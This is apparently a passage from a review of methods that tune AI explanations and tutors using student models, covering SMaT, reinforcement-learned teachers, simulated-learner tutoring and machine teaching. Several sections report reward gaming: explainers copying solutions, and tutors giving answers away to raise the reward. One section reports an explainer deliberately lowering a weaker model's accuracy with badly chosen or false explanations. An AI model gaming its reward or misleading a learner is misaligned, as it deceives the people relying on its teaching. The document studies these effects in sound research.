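*Sparsemax* turns any list of numbers into mixing weights by finding the closest list that has no negative entries and adds up to 1. Unlike softmax, it can give exact zeros. For three heads with φ = (1.0, 0.6, −0.2), softmax gives roughly (0.51, 0.34, 0.15) and sparsemax gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). Training starts with equal weights on all heads, which is the same as plain averaging, and ends with zero weight on most of them. The heads that kept some weight usually matched human highlights better than those that lost it. Which layers they came from depended on the task, with opposite patterns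 for images and translations.

For film reviews, this explainer has 48 adjustable numbers, one per head, shared across all reviews. It can't signal the label through the position of its highlights unless some mix of heads already does that. This probably protects SMaT from trivial codes as much as the unaided test does. It also means that SMaT can only choose among attention patterns the teacher model already has, and needs access to the model's internals. Fernandes and colleagues suggest giving gradient-based explainers adjustable parameters as well, but didn't try it.

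They did test how much sparsemax matters, on a task in which a model scores the quality of translations. The table shows the correlation between the student's scores and the teacher model's after 4,200 examples. Without explanations it was 0.7719. (1.5-entmax is a compromise between softmax and sparsemax.)

| Explainer | Sparsemax | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all heads | 0.8193 | 0.7345 | 0.7152 | 0.7781 |
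| SMaT | 0.8630 | 0.7439 | 0.7163 | 0.8002 |

With softmax or 1.5-entmax, students did worse than with no explanations. The first row is surprising because the choice of normalisation made a large difference even though averaging all heads leaves the teacher model's explainer nothing to learn. The likely reason is that the student's own explainer also learns a mix of heads. Sparsemax would let the student match the explanation with a few heads and leave the others free for its main task. If so, part of the benefit of sparsemax comes from how the student learns from explanations and has little to do with their quality.

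### How much the students gained

For film reviews, the teacher model was a small transformer called ELECTRA, which classified 91% of the reviews correctly, and the student was a network of the same kind. The next table shows the median simulation accuracy, in per cent, over five training runs. "Gradient × input" multiplies the sensitivity to each word by the word's numerical representation.

| Explainer | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
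|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.72 | 83.44 | 84.84 |
| Gradient norm | 81.66 | 82.98 | 84.78 |
| Gradient × input | 84.83 | 81.15 | 83.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.99 | 81.79 | 84.20 |
| Attention, all heads | 83.00 | 85.72 | 90.08 |
| Attention, last layer | 80.91 | 83.15 | 91.47 |
| SMaT | 91.48 | 92.56 | 92.84 |

With 500 reviews, SMaT raised simulation accuracy by almost ten points over labels alone and by nearly seven over the best static explainer. A student trained on those 500 reviews with SMaT did as well as one trained on 2,000 with last-layer attention. With 2,000 reviews, SMaT's lead over last-layer attention shrank to 1.4 points. SMaT helped most when examples were scarce, which is encouraging for teaching people.

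There is reason to discount the ten points somewhat, because the students that got only labels were weak. With 2,000 labelled reviews and no explanations, the BERT student of Pruthi and colleagues already agreed with its teacher model about as often as the SMaT student here. The networks differ, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that a better-trained student would have had less to gain. Fernandes and colleagues trained their students with plain gradient descent and their teacher models with a more elaborate version.

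The static explainers may also have been at a disadvantage. Pruthi and colleagues kept only the top 10% of words, while Fernandes and colleagues gave every word some weight, which they say might explain why the static methods did worse than in earlier work. The student's explainer always used attention, too, which presumably made attention-based explanations easier to match. The study had no random highlights for comparison.

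The gains were much smaller on images, which were tested with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories such as "butterfly" and "television". With 2,250 pictures, simulation accuracy was 81.16% without explanations, 82.53% with the average of all heads and 83.09% with SMaT. With 9,000 pictures, the figures were 85.20%, 85.92% and 85.96%, so tuning the explainer no longer made any real difference.

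In the third task, a model reads a sentence with its machine translation and predicts how experts would rate the translation. The data cover six language pairs. The teacher model was not very good at this and had a correlation of only 0.63 with the experts. The students' correlations with the teacher model were:

| Explainer | 2,100 translations | 4,200 translations | 8,400 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
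| None | 0.7457 | 0.7719 | 0.7891 |
| Gradient norm | 0.8065 | 0.8535 | 0.8638 |
| Gradient × input | 0.6846 | 0.6922 | 0.7141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6686 | 0.7086 | 0.7036 |
| Attention, all heads | 0.8120 | 0.8193 | 0.8467 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.7486 | 0.7720 | 0.7798 |
| SMaT | 0.8156 | 0.8630 | 0.8561 |

With 8,400 translations, the simple gradient norm had a higher median than SMaT. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to chance in which language pairs the student's examples came from, and the two methods' results overlap across the five runs. The gradient norm was less reliable with 4,200 translations, where the middle half of its runs ranged from 0.71 to 0.85. Still, it needs no tuning and came very close to SMaT on this task, although it had not helped students on film reviews.

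Fernandes and colleagues write that gradient-based explanations always made students worse on images and translations, but their tables contain two exceptions. The gradient norm helped a great deal on translations, and gradient × input did very slightly better than no explanations on the largest set of images. An earlier draft did not include the gradient norm, so the claim about translations was probably true when they wrote it.

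### What people thought of the explanations

Fernandes and colleagues also measured plausibility. For film reviews they used the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a word people had highlighted gets a higher score than a word they hadn't. Guessing gives 0.5. SMaT scored 0.73, the average of all heads 0.68, the gradient norm 0.65 and integrated gradients 0.53. Using the human highlights to choose the single best head gave 0.75, only slightly more than SMaT, which used no human data. On translations, SMaT and the gradient norm scored about the same, with 0.66 and 0.67 for words in the original sentence, and 0.60 and 0.59 for words in the translation.

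The three volunteers also ranked four explanations of each image, and a rating system designed for game players turned the rankings into scores. SMaT scored highest at 4.3, followed by the average of all heads (0.7), integrated gradients (−2.1) and gradient × input (−2.7). The researchers knew the volunteers, who were graduates or graduate students, but the explanations were unlabelled and shown in random order.

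These people judged explanations but did not study them and then take a test, so the results measure plausibility and don't show whether SMaT's explanations would teach a person anything. Fernandes and colleagues regard success with student models as a good proxy for human-like explanations, but their translation results fit this only loosely. Integrated gradients matched human highlights better than last-layer attention did, but made students clearly worse at predicting the teacher model, while last-layer attention made hardly any difference. An explanation can also be plausible, or help a student, without being faithful, and Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about judging explanations by simulation alone.

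### Tests and relatives since 2025

Attention has done well with student models in nearly every comparison so far, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues may have found out why. Besides giving attributions to student translation models, they trained a separate transformer to reproduce each method's attributions from a sentence and its translation. The better this network identified a method's three highest-scoring words, the more that method's attributions helped the students. Attention was the easiest to reproduce. Transformer students may learn most from explanations that a transformer can easily produce. SMaT searches only among such explanations, so it could lose some of its advantage with other kinds of learner, including people.

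How much an explanation helps a machine student can also depend on how the student uses it. Hong and Roth compared language models that read explanations in a prompt with smaller students that trained on them. When the explanations were attributions turned into sentences with a template, the gains for one kind of student correlated weakly or even negatively with the gains for the other. An explainer tuned for one kind might therefore do little for the other.

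Newer methods tend to keep SMaT's criterion but don't use its gradient, partly because they deal with written text. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a language model for step-by-step reasoning that lets a second model predict its answer to a changed version of the question. In one set of tests, the prompt contained a cue such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the second model had to judge whether the cue had swayed the answer. Its score, which accounted for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 35 points. On more general changes to the question, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Unlike SMaT, this method retrains the model it explains, so Hase and Potts mix some of the model's existing answers into the training data to keep those answers stable. The second model also sees the reasoning when it predicts, so it is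 not tested unaided.

*AutoScaffold* (2026) comes closer to one. It uses a teacher program to adjust the hints that a student language model gets while practising mathematics problems. The hints help with the problems and don't explain any model. To check that the student isn't becoming dependent on hints, the program monitors how well it does without them on 200 held-out problems. The program gives more help with problems that the student fails on every attempt. Unlike SMaT, it also slowly withdraws help from problems that the student solves more than half the time.

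## Rewarding a language model when its student understands

SMaT's gradient method doesn't work directly on sentences, so researchers who optimise written explanations have mostly used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how well a student model does. They have also mostly taught students to solve problems rather than to predict another model's outputs, so the scores below measure task accuracy.

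### Writing the steps to a known solution

*Distillation* is a common way to improve a small language model by training it on reasoning that a larger model wrote while solving problems. The larger model has usually been trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, see two problems with training the larger model this way. If it never solves a hard problem, it never gets a reward on that problem and so can't learn from it. And a model that is good at finding answers is not necessarily good at writing explanations a student can use.

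The *Reinforcement-Learned Teacher* (RLT) receives a question and its solution, and only has to write the steps that connect them. Despite its name, it is an explainer, because the solutions come from a dataset. Its text doesn't record how any model found the answer, which matters for faithfulness but doesn't affect the reward.

To score an explanation, the researchers give a student model the question, the explanation and the correct solution, in that order, and read off the probability that the student assigns to each token (a word or part of one). Write q for the question, t for the explanation, s for the solution, π_S for the student's probabilities and π_E for the explainer's. The reward is

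r = r_SS − λ r_KL,

r_SS = avg[ log π_S(s | t, q) ] + α min[ log π_S(s | t, q) ],

r_KL = avg[ KL(π_E(t | s, q) ‖ π_S(t | q)) ] + α max[ KL(π_E(t | s, q) ‖ π_S(t | q)) ].

The first term, r_SS, covers the tokens of the solution and is high when the explanation leads the student to assign the solution a high probability. The second, r_KL, covers the tokens of the explanation. At each token, it compares the explainer's predictions, made with the solution in view, with the student's predictions from the question and the explanation so far. It is large when the explanation takes steps that the student considers unlikely. The minimum and maximum keep a single very unlikely step from being averaged away in a long text. Cetin and colleagues set λ = 3 and α = 0.01. Nearly every explanation changes these probabilities a little, so the explainer gets useful feedback from the start of training.

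### Why the first term is not enough

Suppose the question is what the whole numbers from 1 to 20 add up to, and the solution is 210. One explanation is "The answer is 210". Another shows that pairing 1 with 20, 2 with 19 and so on gives ten pairs that each add up to 21, so the total is 10 × 21. Say the student gives the solution a probability of 0.99 after the first explanation and 0.90 after the second. The logarithms are −0.010 and −0.105, so the bare answer scores higher on the first term alone, although it wouldn't help anyone add up the numbers from 1 to 30.

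The next step is to add the penalty, leaving out the α terms for simplicity. If the explainer gives every word it writes a probability of 1, the divergence at each word is −log of the student's probability for that word. If, from the question alone, the student gives each word of "The answer is" a probability of 1 but gives "210" only 0.02, the divergence is 3.91 at "210" and zero at the other three words, which averages 0.978. The pairing explanation doesn't jump straight to the answer. If the student gives each of its words a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.105.

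| Explanation | First term | Penalty before weighting | Reward with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 210" | −0.010 | 0.978 | −2.94 |
| Pairing the numbers | −0.105 | 0.105 | −0.42 |

When Cetin and colleagues trained an explainer without the penalty, it did learn to repeat the solution. One problem asked for the number of sheets needed to print N pages double-sided, and the explainer's reasoning copied the written solution almost word for word, including the code. Students trained on such texts scored 34.10% on average across three tests of mathematics and science, lower than the 39.17% the same model had scored before any training.

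The penalty can also discourage new ideas that the student needs, because these can surprise it just as unjustified steps do. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a reward with the same two parts from variational inference, a standard method for approximating one probability distribution with another. If both parts had equal weight, the ideal explainer would write the reasoning that the student itself produces when it gets the problem right. That is a sensible target for a student that sometimes succeeds, but it leaves less room for ideas the student would never have had.

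### What students learned from the text

The explainer and the student that supplied the reward were both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The explainer was trained on about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. It then wrote explanations for the same problems, and the researchers trained new students on these explanations. The student that supplied the reward had read an explanation of each problem, but the new students were tested without help. Their test combined a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of competition problems (MATH 500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

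The strongest baseline, Bespoke, used the same problems with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) that another model had tidied up. The table gives the average score on the three tests, in per cent. These are small models from 2025, and only the differences between the rows matter here.

| Source of explanations | 7B student, 1,000 problems | 7B student, 17,000 problems | 32B student, 1,000 problems | 32B student, 17,000 problems |
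|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 39.17 | 39.17 | 53.23 | 53.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1, edited (Bespoke) | 42.37 | 46.60 | 65.60 | 71.47 |
| RLT, unedited | 47.43 | 49.50 | 71.37 | 73.23 |

Students trained on the RLT's text scored higher in every column, even when the student was more than four times the size of the explainer. As with SMaT, the lead was larger when there were fewer examples. The leads with 17,000 problems are less certain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and each student answered them once, so one more correct answer raises the average by 1.1 points, which is more than half of the 32B student's 1.8-point lead. On a separate coding benchmark, the 7B student trained on the RLT's text did slightly worse than the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's (34.63% against 36.10%).

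Another comparison better isolates the effect of training a model to explain. The researchers trained the same 7B model in the ordinary way to solve problems, used its reasoning to teach a fresh copy, and then trained that copy with reinforcement learning. This copy scored 38.60%, or 43.93% if GPT-4.1 mini first rewrote the reasoning. A copy that started from the RLT's explanations scored 50.53%.

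The reward measures only how the student reads an explanation, but it also predicts how much a student will learn from it. Cetin and colleagues had the explainer write 16 explanations for each problem before its reinforcement learning began, ranked them by reward, and trained 16 students, one on each rank. The correlation between rank and the students' later scores was above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations alone gave about 90% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave, so a good deal of the benefit comes from telling good explanations from bad ones. However, both the small explainer and the student that supplied the reward had first trained on examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

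A model trained to explain may also adapt to a new subject more easily than one trained to solve problems. In the countdown game, a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The RLT had never trained on this game, but it wrote explanations for 16,000 solved games. Students trained on those explanations did better than a model trained directly on the game with reinforcement learning.

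All of these students were machines, and people may want quite different explanations. The RLT's explanations were on average 39% longer than the edited ones from DeepSeek-R1, and few people would read thousands of them. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) asked people to rate several kinds of reasoning text. They found DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which is often used to train student models, less predictable and less comprehensible than correct steps generated by an algorithm.

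### Choosing which questions to explain

An RLT explains every problem it gets. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) instead gives its explainer a budget, a fixed share of the questions on which it can help a weaker student model. Like a tutor with limited time, the explainer has to choose which questions to help with. Here the explainer is also the teacher model, because it passes on its own reasoning. It works from examples in its prompt, and neither model is retrained.

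In the main experiment, the student answered 58% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly by itself and 63% when it got an explanation for every question. To choose questions, the explainer first saw a few examples of how the student had answered with and without help. It then predicted the student's confidence in the right answer to each new question without help (ĉ_pre) and with help (ĉ_post), and ranked the questions by expected utility:

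Û = ĉ_post − ĉ_pre.

If it predicts that confidence would rise from 0.3 to 0.8 on one question and from 0.85 to 0.9 on another, the first has a utility of 0.5 and the second 0.05, so the first question gets the explanation.

With a budget of 20%, this raised accuracy by up to 7 points. With 40%, accuracy reached 71%, compared with 63% when everything was explained. Explaining everything did worse because the explainer is sometimes wrong, which hurts on questions the student would otherwise have got right. Using the student's true confidence instead of the predictions raised peak accuracy to 81%, so a better model of the student could improve the results. These figures assume that the explainer knows the correct answers when ranking. When it had to rely on its own answers, the gain at a budget of 20% was at most 2 points, although a much stronger explainer raised a different student's accuracy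 by up to 5.

Saha and colleagues also tried to adapt the wording to the student, but this had a less clear effect than choosing when to help. They showed the explainer human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones, and had it write similar ones. Peak accuracy rose to about 73%. With a larger explainer, the advantage was 2.4 points but was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

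In all of these experiments, the student had the explanation while it answered the question. A further experiment tested whether explanations helped with later questions that had none. Over five rounds, the larger explainer, LLaMA-65B, added ten explained examples to the prompt of a LLaMA-7B student, whose accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6%. With the same number of examples but no explanations, accuracy rose to 59%, so most of the gain came from having more examples. The largest difference between the two conditions was 4 points (p = 0.04). The explained examples were still in the prompt when the student answered, so the experiment did not test whether it could remember them.

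An explainer can also use a good model of the student to do harm. When the explainer chose to explain the questions with the lowest expected utility, the student's accuracy fell to random chance once 60% of the questions came with explanations. In a separate comparison, the researchers prompted the explainer with false explanations to imitate, which lowered the student's accuracy by about 2 points relative to honest help. The choice of which questions to explain again had a larger effect than the wording of the explanations.

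### Tutors that practise on simulated learners

A tutor that holds a conversation can ask questions and respond to what the student does. Training one by reinforcement learning takes many thousands of conversations, so researchers use a *simulated learner*, a language model that stands in for a person. In an early example, *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trained a tutor to choose replies that a simulated learner would probably answer correctly and that GPT-4o judged to be good teaching. This method does not account for anything after the learner's next reply.

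Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor model with 7 billion parameters by rewarding whole conversations. After each conversation, a simulated learner attempts the mathematics problem several times, and the reward is the share of correct attempts. If any of several judge models flags the tutor for giving the solution away or being otherwise unhelpful, the reward falls by λ. The table shows the effect of different penalties.

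| Penalty λ | Rise in the learner's success rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The simulated learner retakes the same problem with the whole conversation in view, so the middle column partly measures how well it can copy. A tutor with no penalty does best on that measure by teaching badly, so the trade-off the researchers describe between student success and good teaching may partly reflect copying.

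Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, redesigned the test to stop this. The simulated learner gets a variant of the problem, with different numbers or a different story but the same method of solution. It can see its own side of the conversation, but the program replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder. If p_pre is its success rate on the variant before the conversation and p_post its rate afterwards, the gain is

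Δ = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre)

when p_post is higher, and simply p_post − p_pre otherwise. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as 0.25, because the learner made up a quarter of the possible improvement.

A judge model also checks that everything the tutor stated was correct, and that the tutor neither gave the solution nor left only a trivial step. A conversation that fails either check gets a fixed penalty, regardless of how much the learner gained. If the tutor writes too much, the reward for a positive gain is also smaller.

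Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem should have made it pointless to give the solution away. To test this, Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor (4 billion parameters) with and without these two conditions. The tutor gave the solution away in 31% of conversations with the conditions and 61% without them, and the gains were 0.25 and 0.23 respectively. So giving the solution away no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, and training didn't remove it. The simulated learner can copy the tutor's method into its own reply, and the copy stays visible during the test. For a model whose parameters never change, text it has copied is as useful as text it has worked out. The experiments with fraction problems and school mathematics suggest that, for people, copied text is probably less useful than text they have worked out. Each version of the tutor came from a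 single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

The full method did change how tutors teach. In a larger version, with 27 billion parameters, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, and direct explanation fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The reward has no term for justification, but a student that justifies a step writes down reasoning it can reuse in the test. But the tutor completely stopped asking students to work independently, which is the fading that Pea considers essential to scaffolding. Each training episode covered a single problem, so the tutor gained nothing by gradually withdrawing help.

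In *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a checker reads each of the tutor's messages before the simulated learner does. If a message contains the final answer, the checker blocks it and the tutor gets a stock complaint such as "Don't directly show me the answer," but partial solutions get through. Most of the simulated learners also accept only one kind of help, such as a plan of the steps or a comparison of two methods, and the tutor has to work out which kind from their complaints.

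Across seven kinds of simulated learner, accuracy was 36% without a tutor, 48.6% with the untrained tutor and 69.0% with the trained one. Part of this improvement must come from getting more messages past the filter, which the researchers built. Some of it seems more general, since a simulated learner with no preferred kind of help scored 76.2% with the trained tutor, against 63.1% with a tutor trained only on learners of that kind. But the final test used the same problem, with the accepted messages still in view, so it doesn't show that the learner could solve a new one.

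Xu and colleagues found that penalising the tutor for blocked messages made it worse on an outside benchmark of teaching. Its score fell from 79.2% to 66.0% with the larger of two penalties. Macina and colleagues did need a penalty, but the filter in Sherpa had already made final answers useless to the tutor. The added penalty also punished good help that was the wrong kind for the learner.

### Where people came in

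None of these studies tested what people learned from the tutor, and *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the wider field, found little evidence on whether people learn, remember or transfer anything. Xu and colleagues asked 96 high-school teachers to compare replies from their trained tutor with replies from the original model, and the teachers preferred the trained tutor in 79.6% of comparisons, ignoring ties. The researchers had added a request for a particular kind of help to each student's message, so the teachers were partly judging how well the tutor followed requests.

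How well this reward works depends largely on whether simulated students resemble real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that language models told to play a student imitate real students poorly, and that training them on real students' messages helps but leaves clear differences. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated learners from the records of real chess players, writers of English as a second language and mathematics students. The simulated chess players chose the same move as the real player in 51.5% of new positions, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4 when it was given the player's history and told to imitate them.

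The simulated players were less realistic in how they responded to teaching. After reading advice about a mistake, they switched to the recommended move 90.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues count this as a strength, since a simulated learner that ignores advice can't train a tutor. But although the mistakes in the data were real, a language model wrote the advice and a chess engine supplied the recommended move, so the data don't show how people react to advice. People would probably follow the advice less often.

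Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor, with a reward based on how much its advice improved the simulated player's move. Eight competitive players rated replies without knowing which tutor had written them. They found no misleading error in 90.5% of the trained tutor's replies, compared with 75.7% for the same tutor before reinforcement learning and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player. Ratings for personalisation, out of 5, were 3.93, 2.80 and 2.42, in the same order. However, only the first tutor's reward also included checks on its teaching style and its description of the board, which may explain much of these differences. Ratings for how well the replies taught were closer, at 3.31, 2.99 and 3.08.

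## Choosing explanations with a model of what the learner believes

The methods in the last two sections test explanations on student models thousands of times, which is more trials than people can take part in. Another approach is to write down how a person probably learns from what they see, then calculate which examples or explanations would teach them most. The calculation needs no student, but its quality depends on how accurate that assumption about learning is. The main results in this section come from studies with people, unlike most of the results so far.

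### Machine teaching

*Machine teaching* is the study of how to choose examples for a learner when the teacher already knows the right rule. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a rule that labels numbers between 0 and 1 as negative below some threshold and positive above it. A learner who sees random labelled numbers needs about 1,000 of them to find the threshold to within 0.001. A learner who can choose which numbers to ask about can halve the remaining range each time, and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

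In general, the teacher looks for the set of examples D that minimises

Risk(θ̂) + η Cost(D), where θ̂ = Learn(D).

Learn is the learner's way of drawing conclusions from examples, and θ̂ is the conclusion. Risk measures how far θ̂ is from the right rule θ\*. Cost can be the number of examples or the effort of studying them, and η sets how much Cost matters. This is a two-level problem like SMaT's, with the learner's problem inside the teacher's. SMaT can train its student and observe the result, but when the learner is a person, the teacher has to guess Learn.

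Zhu and colleagues show how a wrong guess can spoil a lesson. Suppose the right rule is y = 2x, and the teacher can show one example. An ordinary learner who sees x = 1 and y = 2 concludes that the multiplier is 2. A cautious learner, who uses a method called ridge regression, pulls every estimate towards zero and concludes

θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ),

which is 1 if λ = 1. A teacher who knows this can exaggerate and show y = 4, so that the cautious learner arrives at 2. But an ordinary learner who gets the exaggerated example concludes that the multiplier is 4. The exaggerated example is also false, and Zhu and colleagues note that lying to students raises ethical questions. The methods below all use true labels or an AI's actual outputs.

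The two-example lesson for the threshold has a similar weakness. It works for any learner whose beliefs always fit the examples, but a person may not be able to tell two almost identical examples apart.

### A learner who switches between rules

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, assumed a less perfect learner, who holds one rule at a time from a fixed list that includes the right one. The learner keeps the rule as long as it gives correct answers. When it fails, they switch at random to a rule from the list, and are less likely to pick rules that have already given wrong answers.

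Each rule h gives an image x a score h(x). The sign of the score is the rule's answer and its size is the rule's confidence. The correct answer y is +1 or −1. After the learner has seen a set of images T, the model gives each rule the probability

P(h | T) ∝ P(h) ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(−α h(x) y)),

where the product covers only the images that h gets wrong. P(h) is the probability that the learner starts with the rule, and α sets how heavily mistakes count. If α is infinite, one mistake eliminates a rule for good, as older theories of teaching assumed. The learner's expected error is the sum of P(h | T) err(h) over all the rules, where err(h) is the share of all images that h gets wrong.

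Suppose someone is learning to tell viceroy butterflies from monarchs, which look very similar, and might hold one of three rules:

- Viceroys have a black band across the hindwing. This is the right rule.
- Viceroys are smaller. This gives the wrong answer for 10% of the pictures.
- Viceroys are darker. This gives the wrong answer for 40% of the pictures.

The learner is equally likely to start with each rule. The teacher has two images, each of a viceroy with the band. The viceroy in image A is large and dark, so only the size rule fails. The viceroy in image B is small and pale, so only the colour rule fails. If α = 0.5 and the failing rule has h(x)y = −2, its weight is multiplied by 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

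| | Band rule | Size rule | Colour rule | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 16.7% |
| After image A | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 18.8% |
| After image B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 9.1% |

The teacher should show image B. Image A has a correct label and contradicts a wrong rule, but it raises the expected error because a learner who gives up the nearly correct size rule may switch to the much worse colour rule.

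Nobody knows a fast way to find the smallest set of images that brings the error down to a given level when there are thousands to choose from (the problem is NP-hard). Singla and colleagues' algorithm, STRICT, is greedy, meaning it repeatedly adds whichever single image helps most. It scores each image by the error that would remain if the weights were not rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, this score starts at 0.167 and would fall to 0.142 with image A or 0.069 with image B. Adding an image can raise the expected error but never this score, and an image lowers the score by less when the learner has already seen more images. Singla and colleagues use these two properties to prove that the greedy algorithm never needs vastly more images than the smallest possible set contains.

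### EXPLAIN

STRICT tells learners only the correct label of each image. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) added explanations and called the method EXPLAIN. They trained a neural network to classify the images, then used it to make a heat map for each image, showing the regions that counted towards the correct label. The learner guesses the category of an image, then sees the label and the heat map.

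The method assumes that a clear heat map makes learners more confident in dropping rules that have failed. It measures a map's difficulty by

diff(e) = −(1/J) Σⱼ e(j) log e(j),

where e(j) is the brightness of pixel j, from 0 to 1, and J is the number of pixels. This is zero if the map highlights every pixel fully or not at all, and larger if it half-highlights many of them. Each image then contributes a factor

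E = 1 / (1 + exp(−β diff(e))),

which is 0.5 for the clearest possible map and approaches 1 for a muddled one. A second factor, D, works the same way and favours images that resemble others of their category, because STRICT tended to pick odd ones.

In the published formula, E and D multiply the weight of every rule, including the right one, so they cancel out when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. They still affect which images EXPLAIN picks, because the greedy step uses the weights before rescaling. In the butterfly example, a perfectly clear map would halve image A's score to 0.071, while image B's score would stay at 0.069 even with a completely muddled map, so B would still narrowly win. In effect, EXPLAIN is more likely to pick images with clear heat maps. The choice doesn't depend on what the map highlights, so equally sharp maps of the black band and an antenna would get the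 same E.

The list of rules contains 100 simple classifiers, which all use 64 features computed by the same neural network. Some separate one category from the rest, some separate part of a category or a pair of categories, and the rest are random. EXPLAIN keeps a separate set of probabilities over these rules for each category. Using the network's features avoids having to ask people how they see the images, but it assumes that images with similar features also look similar to people.

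Mac Aodha and colleagues tested the method on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with about 40 people for each combination of method and task. The three tasks were to identify five species of butterfly, tell healthy retinas from two kinds of diseased retina in medical scans, and recognise three handwritten Chinese characters. Each person studied 20 images, then classified 20 new ones without feedback or heat maps. The table shows the average accuracy on the new images, in per cent.

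| Task | Random images | Random images with heat maps | STRICT (no heat maps) | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.20 | 67.31 | 65.00 | 68.33 |
| Retinal scans | 51.05 | 62.58 | 64.63 | 72.38 |
| Chinese characters | 47.05 | 58.90 | 51.91 | 46.35 |

Comparing the first two columns shows that the heat maps added 11.5 points for the scans and 11.9 for the characters, but only 2.1 for the butterflies, perhaps because those pictures came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and show the insects in many different poses. These gains are large compared with those in the studies of people in earlier sections, and they remained after the heat maps were removed. Subtracting the second column from the last gives the effect of choosing the images, which was 9.8 points for the scans, 1.0 for the butterflies (which could easily be chance with groups of this size) and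 −12.6 for the characters.

The failure on Chinese characters seems to come from a wrong assumption about the learner. EXPLAIN's fourth image showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and most people got it wrong. Everyone taught by EXPLAIN saw the same sequence, so one bad choice affected the whole group, whereas the random methods gave each person different images.

Mac Aodha and colleagues then asked 51 workers to group the handwritten characters by appearance, and rebuilt the rules from these judgements. They also checked all 717 heat maps by hand and marked 128 as bad. With both changes, a new group taught by EXPLAIN scored 65.44%, the best result on this task. The experiment can't show which change mattered more. However, STRICT, which doesn't use heat maps, gained only about one point from the new rules (53.06%), so much of EXPLAIN's improvement may have come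 from the hand-checked maps.

### Estimating the learner from their answers

EXPLAIN fixes the whole lesson before it starts. Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015), in *Becoming the Expert*, had already built a method that adapts to each learner. It records whether the learner classifies each image correctly and assumes they would do similarly on images that look similar. From this, it estimates how likely they are to classify each remaining image correctly. It then shows the image that would most reduce the expected mistakes on the others if the learner got it right.

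The researchers tested this on four image tasks with 25 to 35 people per group. On an unaided test, people taught by the adaptive method, which took their mistakes into account, averaged 0.73, compared with 0.67 for people shown random images. Another group saw a fixed sequence that the same algorithm computed by assuming the learner always answers correctly. They averaged 0.64, which was lower than the random-image group.

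The adaptive method did not beat random selection on pictures of leaves. Each category was a genus, whose species can look quite different. People tended to assume each category had one typical look, and often concentrated on a single species. Adapting to their answers wasn't enough to correct this.

Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022), in *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, estimated how learners change over time. They recorded 150 people learning each of three image tasks and trained neural networks to predict the answers of people who were not in the training data. For two of the tasks, networks that used a person's earlier answers predicted better than one that treated all learners as the same and unchanging. For the third, in which people learned least, the simpler network did slightly better. In all the models, people share one fixed set of visual features and differ only in which ones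 they rely on, and none of the models includes forgetting. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggested using such predictions to choose teaching images, but did not test this.

A learner's mistakes can also reveal a specific misconception. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) gives an example with fractions. A pupil who answers 2/5 to 1/5 × 2/5 has kept the denominator, as if adding, and needs more multiplication examples. A pupil who answers 2/6 to 1/2 + 1/4 has added the numerators and denominators separately, as if the rule for multiplication applied, and needs more addition examples.

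Their method, AToM, has a list of learner types α, each with different starting beliefs. After each answer, it picks the type that best explains all the answers so far:

α̂ = argmax over α of Σᵢ log p(ŷᵢ | examples before i, xᵢ, α),

where ŷᵢ is the learner's answer to question xᵢ. It then picks the next example that would most raise this type's belief in the right rule. It assumes that learners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

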